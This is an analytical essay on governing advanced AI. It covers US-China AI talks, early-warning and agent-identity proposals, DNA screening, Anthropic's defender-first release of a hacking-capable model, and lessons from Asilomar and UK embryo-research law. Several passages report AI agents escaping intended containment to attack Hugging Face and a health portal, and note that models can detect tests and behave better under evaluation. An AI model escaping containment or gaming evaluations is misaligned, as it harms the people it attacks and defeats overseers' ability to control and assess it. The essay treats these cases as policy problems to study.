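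But governments had a much easier choice over ozone. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett cites a US government estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if it acted alone. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes. In the example of the two racing countries, by contrast, a country that holds back alone loses $500 billion, and no safe substitute is yet as powerful as a frontier model.

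Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about 25% since 2012. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret training run releases nothing into the air that identifies it, so inspectors enforcing an AI treaty would need access to the computing equipment.

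### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The two governments first made AI part of their regular trade talks in September 2026, at a round in New York, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the discussion. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the American statement uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

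A channel for sharing AI incidents between countries works only if they agree on what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has no such federal requirement for frontier AI. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese health portal instead of an Australian one, the US government might not have known that it had anything to report.

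玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes similar plans for the next round. Negotiators would discuss how to classify risks, which losses of control each side must report, how quickly it must report them, and what happens if it doesn't. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could be a first step towards mutual recognition of tests, although neither government has promised to accept the other's results.

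Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

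The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether the round took place or what it achieved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

China says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026), whereas Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence on non-military AI but can't inspect data centres or set binding limits, so its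 role is closer to that of the ozone scientists than to that of the IAEA.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, called for tools to pace AI development. Governments can build such tools, including ways to verify a limit, before they agree that a limit is needed. Verification research takes years, so without this early work, a government that decided to slow down in an emergency would have no way to check that its rival had done the same.

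Leading Chinese experts have rejected calls from American executives to slow AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development matters above all. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. The two countries could exchange such reports through the new US-China channel without either having to slow down first.

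## Preparing society: shared systems for detection, defence and recovery

Even if the United States and China agreed on incident reports or compute limits, those rules would apply only to the few developers that train the largest models. Other people get the same abilities later, as training becomes cheaper or someone publishes a model's weights, and there are too many of them for a regulator to supervise. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

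Once an ability has spread that far, protection has to come from social infrastructure, the shared institutions and systems outside the developers that let a society notice, absorb and recover from harm caused by AI. Bernardi and colleagues divide these measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick an arms maker's staff into giving away their passwords. Avoidance would include making staff email addresses hard to find. Defence would include training staff to spot such emails and letting very few people open secret designs. Remedy would include planting false designs on the company's servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen files.

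### The time before capabilities spread

Estimates of the lag range from three months to a year. The research group Epoch AI calculated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months that December. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, forecast that many other developers would match the hacking ability of the company's Claude Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027.

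The first two estimates compare open models with the frontier on general ability. Anthropic's estimate concerns one dangerous skill, and it may cover rivals that keep their weights private. At least one rival seems to have caught up on the early side. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in mid-October an unreleased OpenAI model produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a Linux computer, at about $1,279 each. Anthropic had earlier spent just under $2,000 turning one known Linux flaw into such an attack, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). But OpenAI is among the richest developers, so its progress is weak evidence of when a criminal will be able to download a model with the same skill.

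Six months is long enough to repair a known software flaw, update a DNA company's screening software or rehearse a power cut, but too short to replace hospital machines that no longer receive updates. Even the first fully tested Covid vaccine, which was developed exceptionally fast, won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A delay before a model spreads therefore helps most when defenders already know what they need to do.

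| System | Who runs it | How far it exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and registration for AI agents | Governments or private networks | Proposals and private experiments |
| Early warning with agreed responses | A government coordinator and expert groups | Detailed designs |
| Release to defenders first | Developers | In use since April 2026 |
| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA | Common among large companies, but with gaps |
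| Emergency response | Hospitals, utilities and government agencies | Plans exist for cyberattacks and epidemics; few people have tested them against AI |

### Identity for AI agents

Hugging Face detected and contained an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 but couldn't tell from the traffic whose agents they were. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) reports that their owner was identified only when Hugging Face's investigation connected with a separate one at OpenAI. Human hackers are hard to trace too, but an agent can act on many systems at machine speed, and its operator may not know what it is doing.

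Hadfield proposes that governments register AI agents much as they register companies. The company register gives an address for legal papers, so a supplier with a claim against a company doesn't have to track down its shareholders. An agent's entry would similarly name a person or business that is responsible for it. As in her proposed registry of models, customers would have to check the entry, and the government could revoke it. She thinks agents may eventually need to own assets and be sued in their own name, as corporations can.

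Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe the technical parts. "Identity binding" verifies the identity of a person or company and links them to an agent, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A certificate attests to facts about the agent, such as which tools it may use. An agent ID carries this information for one running copy of a model, because other copies can have different users and instructions. The owner's name needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action.

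An agent ID is useful only if other people's systems recognise it, so the first company to adopt one gains little. Chan and colleagues contrast this with tools for interrupting an agent or undoing its actions, which help even if nobody else has them. Criminals also have a strong incentive to remove an ID or never get one. Websites could block unidentified agents, but they would first have to distinguish agents from people, and might end up requiring identification from everyone.

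Registration would therefore be most useful for agents that people openly send out to buy, sell and negotiate. It might not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked the company and had no reason to give them an ID for use outside. A simpler remedy for that case would be to require developers to search their logs promptly when a victim asks whether their agents were involved.

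### An early-warning system modelled on banking

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked banks one at a time and paid too little attention to risks that many banks shared. Regulators later agreed the Basel III standards, which require banks with riskier assets to rely more on shareholders' money, so that they can absorb losses. The largest banks need an extra buffer, and regulators can demand another from all banks during a lending boom. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposed a similar system for the models that AI companies use internally.

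One half of the system would handle warnings. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs that a model is evading control, security breaches and hidden flaws from training. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive the reports and CAISI would assess them. Each report would go to one of four standing groups, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. The groups would agree on responses in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network, and could take the worst cases to the National Security Council. Neither agency can currently require these reports, so Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot.

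The other half scores each model on three indicators. "Effective compute-at-risk" estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely connected system in the industry. The second indicator counts hours of expert testing, with less weight for hours from testers who work for the company or have poor access. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, also from 0 to 1.

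Mehta works through an invented "Model X", a research agent with about 400 users inside one company. Its training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, which gives a score of 3.15 × 10^25. But the company disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so officials use the top of the plausible range for each factor:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25

| Indicator | Model X | Illustrative trigger |
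|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk | 6.4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 or more |
| Weighted testing hours | 588 (from 1,680 actual hours) | Under 1,000 |
| Consistency of safe behaviour | 0.62 | Under 0.75 |

Model X sets off all three triggers, so the company would have to restrict its network connections, stop it from writing to the software that feeds other products, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

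Some triggers concern the whole industry. An alert would go out if the same jailbreak worked on models from two or more companies within a set period, or if several companies crossed a danger threshold at about the same time. Requirements would tighten for everyone when capabilities were rising quickly and relax when progress slowed. No single company can see these patterns, which is the best argument for a central coordinator.

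The system could easily miss a model that everyone believes is safely contained. Suppose a model has an autonomy of 1 and the same training compute as Model X, but officials give it a reach of 0.05 because it runs in a sealed test. Its score is 1.5 × 10^25, well below the trigger. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be contained in roughly this way before they reached Hugging Face. Mehta would set a small minimum reach for very capable models, but the minimum would have to be about 0.17 for this model to reach the trigger. That is higher than the reach of Model X, which hundreds of people use.

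Scoring models against the industry's frontier is another weakness, because a model's score can fall without the model becoming safer. If the most autonomous system becomes twice as autonomous, every older model's autonomy score halves. A model that can detect a test can also behave better during the test than in ordinary use. The design also leaves out companies that refuse to take part and models that people have already downloaded.

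False alarms are also likely. Model X reached the top tier only because its owner disclosed too little. The scoring is deliberately designed to encourage disclosure, but this means that a high score may reflect missing information. Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so the alert for shared jailbreaks might go off every week until officials stopped paying attention.

Experience in banking suggests that officials may fail to act even on a good warning. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had seen the weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them fast enough. The Fed has been able to demand the extra boom-time buffer since 2016 but had never done so by 2025. Responses agreed in advance are meant to overcome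 this reluctance, but they work only if they start automatically or someone has to explain publicly why they didn't.

Mehta acknowledges that companies may learn to improve their scores without reducing the danger, as banks did with their risk estimates. He also warns that a government could use the reports to coerce companies it dislikes, and proposes that the law expire unless legislators renew it.

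### DNA orders and emergency plans

Someone who gets a model to explain how to build a virus still needs physical material. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, and many of the largest have done so voluntarily since 2009. A 2024 US policy required federally funded laboratories to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to rewrite it.

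Two tests show that screening of synthetic DNA orders is still easy to evade. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, in a Microsoft-led project, described using AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. They told the software's makers before publishing, and the repaired versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A few cooperating organisations were enough to make that repair, but getting every supplier to screen will probably take a law, because a customer refused by one company can try another.

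Emergency plans are for attacks that get past a society's defences. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Both are useful even when nobody knows whether a person or an AI system caused the damage. The 2017 cyberattack NotPetya showed how much recovery can depend on spare copies of data, which companies can plan to keep offline. It wiped out nearly every copy of the directory that the shipping company Maersk needed to run its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the machine offline, and Maersk used it to rebuild its systems in about ten days.

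The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

### Mythos Preview: defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, because attackers could use it to find and exploit flaws in almost any software. Instead, it gave the model to a group of defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

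Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. There is no public total of how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws have been fixed.

Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Repairs there have been much slower. The May figures below come from Help Net Security. For November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the number of possible flaws, and Anthropic (2026) gives the other two figures.

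| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. The number of reported but unfixed flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. At that rate of repair, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no more reports arrived. Some of the reports are wrong or trivial, and Anthropic probably doesn't hear about every repair, so the real backlog is smaller. But it would have to be several times smaller for maintainers to clear it before rivals match Mythos.

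VulnCheck, a security company, counts only 217 fixes, because it uses the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Neither company explains the difference. On either count, most of what the model found has not been fixed.

Outside reviewers confirmed about 91% of the first 1,900 reports they checked, though Anthropic may have sent them the strongest ones. The model's severity ratings were less reliable. It rated eight of 27 published flaws critical, but only one kept that rating after review, according to Help Net Security. In October Anthropic launched a service that leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports published so far.

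Maintainers were already struggling with reports from other AI tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security messages a month and by August was getting roughly 70. In July, the US government announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to receive and patch flaws faster, and companies set up at least five joint repair projects in about two months.

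A software fix protects only the people who install it. Anthropic reported a Linux flaw that could let a stranger take over certain servers remotely. The core Linux developers fixed it in mid-October with a four-line change, but Hackaday reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major versions of Linux, were still vulnerable on 31 October. By then someone was scanning the internet, apparently for exposed machines. Attackers can learn where a flaw is from the public fix, so the time between its release and its installation can be the most dangerous.

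Few of the first partners were from power, water or healthcare. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many from those industries, in more than 15 countries. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. Two hundred partners is at most 0.2% of that number. A small water company can still benefit when Microsoft fixes Windows, but perhaps nobody in the programme will ever look at the specialised software that runs the company's pumps.

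Defenders' head start was also short, at nine weeks. In the June announcement, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Seven days later it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and researchers soon got around its safeguards.

VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but a successful programme would also lead to few attacks, and we can't tell from this figure which explanation is correct until other people have models like Mythos. The repair figures are easier to interpret. Glasswing worked for companies that could pay engineers to fix their own code, but much less well for volunteers, who needed more people to write and check repairs before more reports could help them.

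### Resilience or prevention

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should put resilience ahead of restricting who can have powerful AI. Restrictions get harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and one leaked model can defeat them. They also concentrate the technology in a few companies. Overlapping defences, by contrast, can keep working when one fails. Defences near the target can also use information that isn't available to a model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can see that the same message went to 10,000 strangers.

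Bernardi and colleagues agree that restrictions will weaken as AI spreads, but they want adaptation to complement them rather than replace them. They warn that some harm may become permanent before society has time to respond.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the opposing argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). People usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, but they can't learn from a disaster that kills everyone or permanently ruins civilisation. A society therefore can't rely on plans for recovery to deal with such an event.

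Whether a defence is good enough depends on how much harm a single failure does. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attacks and criminals try 200 times. There is about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) that at least one attack gets through. If the criminals are trying to defraud bank customers, the defence is excellent, because the bank can refund the two or so customers who lose money. If they are trying to start an epidemic, the same defence will probably fail to prevent a catastrophe.

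| Risk | Could society recover from one failure? | Which argument is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and fake media | Usually | Resilience |
| Attacks on software | Usually, unless many essential services fail together | Resilience, with a delay for repairs |
| An agent that escapes its operator | Yes, while people can still shut it down | Resilience, with better containment |
| An engineered epidemic | Perhaps, but millions might die first | Prevention |
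| Loss of control over far more capable AI | Perhaps not | Prevention |

Screening DNA orders can help prevent an epidemic without restricting AI. It doesn't depend on AI developers, and it would still help after a dangerous model had spread. But current screening misses too much to be relied on alone, so there is a strong case for also keeping the most dangerous biological abilities out of public models.

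Resilience is weakest against a general loss of control. Hugging Face could contain OpenAI's agents because its staff still controlled their own systems. A much more capable AI might interfere with the communications, power supplies and computers that people would need to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is coming soon, and if they are right, restrictions aimed at it would cost a great deal and prevent little. If they are wrong, defences outside the AI developers would probably not be enough. Even then, restrictions can't hold for ever if training keeps getting cheaper, so researchers would need to use the delay to learn how to control such a system.

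## Two technologies regulated early: recombinant DNA and embryo research

After biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another's, producing recombinant DNA, a group of them persuaded their colleagues in 1974 to delay some experiments until they knew whether the work was dangerous. Ten years later, a British committee proposed a limit on experiments with human embryos, where the dispute was more about morality than safety. In both cases the rules came before anyone was known to have been hurt.

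### From a phone call to a city ordinance

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. In June 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn. Donald Fredrickson was director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued its rules on this work, so he knew the events well but was not a neutral observer.

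Berg's decision didn't stop other scientists. In 1972 Mertz helped discover an easy way to splice DNA, but she sterilised the hybrids instead of putting them into bacteria. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) then used the method with genes that seemed less dangerous, and by March 1973 they had copied spliced DNA in living bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that the caution of Berg's laboratory gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, others were soon requesting materials for the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up.

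After Boyer described the results at a conference in June 1973, participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside a cell. It also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

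About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with 16 journalists and a few lawyers. The scientists disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, now wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions that one panel proposed. A British bacteriologist asked that panel's members which of them had handled germs that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had little such experience. On the last evening, a law professor explained how victims of an accident might sue. The next morning the scientists voted to resume most of the work under safeguards, with four or five against. A day later an NIH committee adopted their statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

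The NIH published full guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. That same evening the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on the research. The city then imposed its own temporary ban and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The board met twice a week that autumn and questioned researchers about their plans. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that went further than the federal rules by requiring a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. It also applied to every laboratory in the city, while the NIH could bind only the institutions it funded.

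### Matching containment to an estimated risk

According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the scientists at Asilomar agreed that containment should be part of an experiment's design and should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* reports that they knew these estimates would be little more than intuition at first and expected to revise them as they learned more. The NIH turned these principles into four levels of physical containment.

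| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Restricted access, and cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air |
| P3 | Air pressure that draws air into the laboratory, and safety cabinets for most work |
| P4 | An isolated unit with airlocks, sealed cabinets, showers and treatment of all waste |

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, pressed the conference to add a biological barrier by having researchers use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH called the ordinary laboratory strain EK1 and a deliberately weakened one EK2. An EK3 strain also had to pass tests in animals or other realistic conditions.

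A laboratory could make up for weaker physical containment (P) with stronger biological containment (EK), or the reverse. It needed only P1 and EK1 to copy DNA from a bacterium that already exchanged genes with *E. coli* in nature. To copy random fragments of monkey DNA, it needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. The rules were stricter for monkey DNA because scientists thought the DNA of our close relatives was more likely to contain viruses that could infect people.

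The EK2 standard allowed no more than one in 100 million bacteria to preserve the spliced DNA outside the laboratory. But 10 millilitres of dense culture can hold 10 billion bacteria, so a spill of that size might still leave about 100 that could do this. The NIH therefore didn't rely on weakened bacteria alone. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the weakened bacteria later proved hardier than their makers had believed.

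### What the pause cost and what it prevented

Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was "universally observed". Both had helped organise the conference, and nobody inspected laboratories to check, but Grace came to the same conclusion. The moratorium was fairly easy to obey, since it covered only certain experiments and lasted about seven months. Berg's committee had kept the list of experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

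The guidelines caused longer delays. The NIH didn't substantially relax them until the end of 1978, more than four years after Berg's committee called for the moratorium. Until then, some researchers had to find space in one of the few high-containment laboratories or change their plans.

By then scientists had better evidence. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. The same year, researchers found that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't edit out, so a bacterium given such a gene will rarely make a working protein from it. NIH scientists also tested the original fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* in a P4 laboratory and exposing mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less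 infectious than the virus.

Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. If 100 million experiments had each carried a 3-in-100-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of seeing no disasters would be only about 5% (*e*^−3). The average risk was therefore probably lower than that, though a few experiments could have been much more dangerous than the average.

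The absence of accidents up to 1978 could mean that the rules worked or that the experiments were safe anyway. The record after 1978 is more informative, because the NIH relaxed strict containment and the number of experiments soared. If strict containment had been preventing disasters, some should have followed. None did, so most of the research was probably safe all along, and the strict rules prevented little. This reasoning doesn't apply to experiments that stayed under strict containment, such as those with deadly viruses.

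The scientists may still have been right to stop in 1974, because they didn't have this evidence yet. Many thought the danger was unlikely but too serious to ignore. It is harder to say whether their precautions would have been enough if the danger had been real. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and safety procedures that halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures would prevent half of the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but if it could destroy civilisation, they would delay that destruction by only about a month.

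### Three explanations of Asilomar

Berg and Singer see the recombinant DNA case as successful self-government. They argue that the public trusted scientists because they had raised the alarm about their own work. Congress passed no restrictive law, and the NIH could relax its guidelines as evidence came in. Berg and Singer contrast this with environmental rules that officials impose only after a disaster or keep long after a risk has proved minimal. The flexibility was an achievement, but outside pressure also made scientists comply, which the term "self-government" leaves out. The NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the guidelines, and the scientists at Asilomar feared lawsuits and legislation if they failed to agree.

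*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the public much of the credit, arguing that the long negotiations in Cambridge built the trust that let the city become a centre of biotechnology. The city's ordinance clearly didn't drive the industry away, but Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted it anyway. The evidence that the public improved the rules is stronger, because Cambridge added inspections and covered private laboratories, both of which the scientists had left out. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and other cities also debated local rules, and none simply adopted the federal guidelines.

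Critics also object that the biologist David Baltimore, at the opening session, excluded weapons and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda. Berg and Singer reply that the meeting was short and that human applications were still too speculative to discuss. That is a fair reason for leaving out gene therapy but a weaker one for leaving out weapons, because the Soviet Union was then secretly starting to use the new genetics in a biological weapons programme. Five Soviet scientists attended the conference. One working group, however, recommended a treaty to ban military uses. A fuller discussion at Asilomar probably wouldn't have stopped the Soviet programme, but it might have led more governments to look for such a programme.

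Commercial interests were already involved. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, although both men had signed the call for it. Yi found that Berg knew about the patent application before the conference but that most participants apparently did not. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

Within two years of Asilomar, commercial pressure in the race to copy the insulin gene had begun to affect how scientists treated the NIH guidelines. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF used a DNA carrier that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. His group discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the results for about a month and eventually destroyed the material. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules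 by building the human insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying natural DNA. This was arguably a success for the rules, since a gene built from known parts can't carry a hidden virus.

### Fourteen days

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now keep human embryos alive in a dish, and no British law regulated what researchers could do with them. In 1982 the government set up a 16-member committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, that included doctors, lawyers and a theologian.

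The Warnock report of 1984 proposed that researchers should need a licence to study a human embryo and should never keep one alive for more than 14 days after fertilisation, not counting time in a freezer. At around day 15, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks where the body will form. Until about then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. The committee admitted that biology doesn't identify a single moment when an embryo gains moral importance, but it wanted a precise limit, partly "to allay public anxiety". Three members opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research.

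In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have ended embryo research, but opponents blocked it by using up the time available for debate. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body. Scientists campaigned hard, stressing that research could help parents avoid passing on serious diseases. In April 1990, days after doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease, the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research.

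The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo research. Its chair and more than half of its members must come from outside medicine and embryo research. The HFEA grants research licences for up to three years, and only if the project needs human embryos and serves a purpose listed in law. It can't license anyone to keep an embryo developing past 14 days, which is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

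Parliament has amended the rules several times. In 2001 it added research on serious disease to the permitted purposes, and in 2015 it allowed a treatment that replaces faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy. The Act's definition of an embryo as the product of fertilisation also became outdated. The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that an unfertilised egg could develop after scientists replaced its nucleus. In November 2001 a court ruled that the Act didn't cover cloned human embryos. Within three weeks Parliament banned placing such an embryo in a womb, and higher courts later reversed the ruling.

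For 25 years the 14-day limit hardly restricted anyone, because embryos seldom survived in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for about 13 days and stopped because of the limit, even though for the American team it was a professional guideline and not a federal law. That was the first good evidence that researchers would obey the limit when it restricted their work.

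Scientists now have more reason to want a later limit. In the third and fourth weeks an embryo lays down its basic body plan and begins to form a heart, and research on that period could help explain miscarriages and birth defects. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on growing embryos past 14 days. In November 2024 the HFEA backed a new limit of 28 days, which only Parliament can introduce.

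Opponents argue that the limit was part of a bargain, and that moving it as soon as it gets in the way would show that scientists accepted it only while it did not affect their work. Supporters reply that the committee chose the limit when nobody could say what later research would offer, and that an elected parliament may reconsider a bargain. I think the supporters are right about Parliament's authority, but the opponents have good reason to ask why the next limit would be any firmer. A limit tied to a particular stage of development, with strong reasons for stopping there, would be easier to defend than simply doubling the current one.

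### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Their father carried HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors already had a safe way to prevent a father from passing on HIV during IVF, so the girls faced the risks of editing for little medical benefit. He Jiankui's own data suggested that the editing had not worked the same way in all of their cells.

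Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 forbade clinics to implant gene-edited embryos, but included no specific criminal penalty. Investigators found that He Jiankui had forged the ethics approval for his project. The project didn't need a licence from a specialised national authority that could have compared his documents with its own records. In Britain, a clinic would have needed a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and the law forbids implanting an embryo with edited nuclear DNA. A determined person could still lie to the HFEA, but would have to deceive inspectors as well as a hospital.

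Professional norms failed too. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts a 2015 meeting, which Berg helped organise on the model of Asilomar, where scientists, lawyers and ethicists discussed editing human embryos. A larger summit that year concluded that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed, but nobody was responsible for enforcing that conclusion. Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's plans, and some advised him against them, but none warned the public. The news came out when a journalist found documents in a register of clinical trials.

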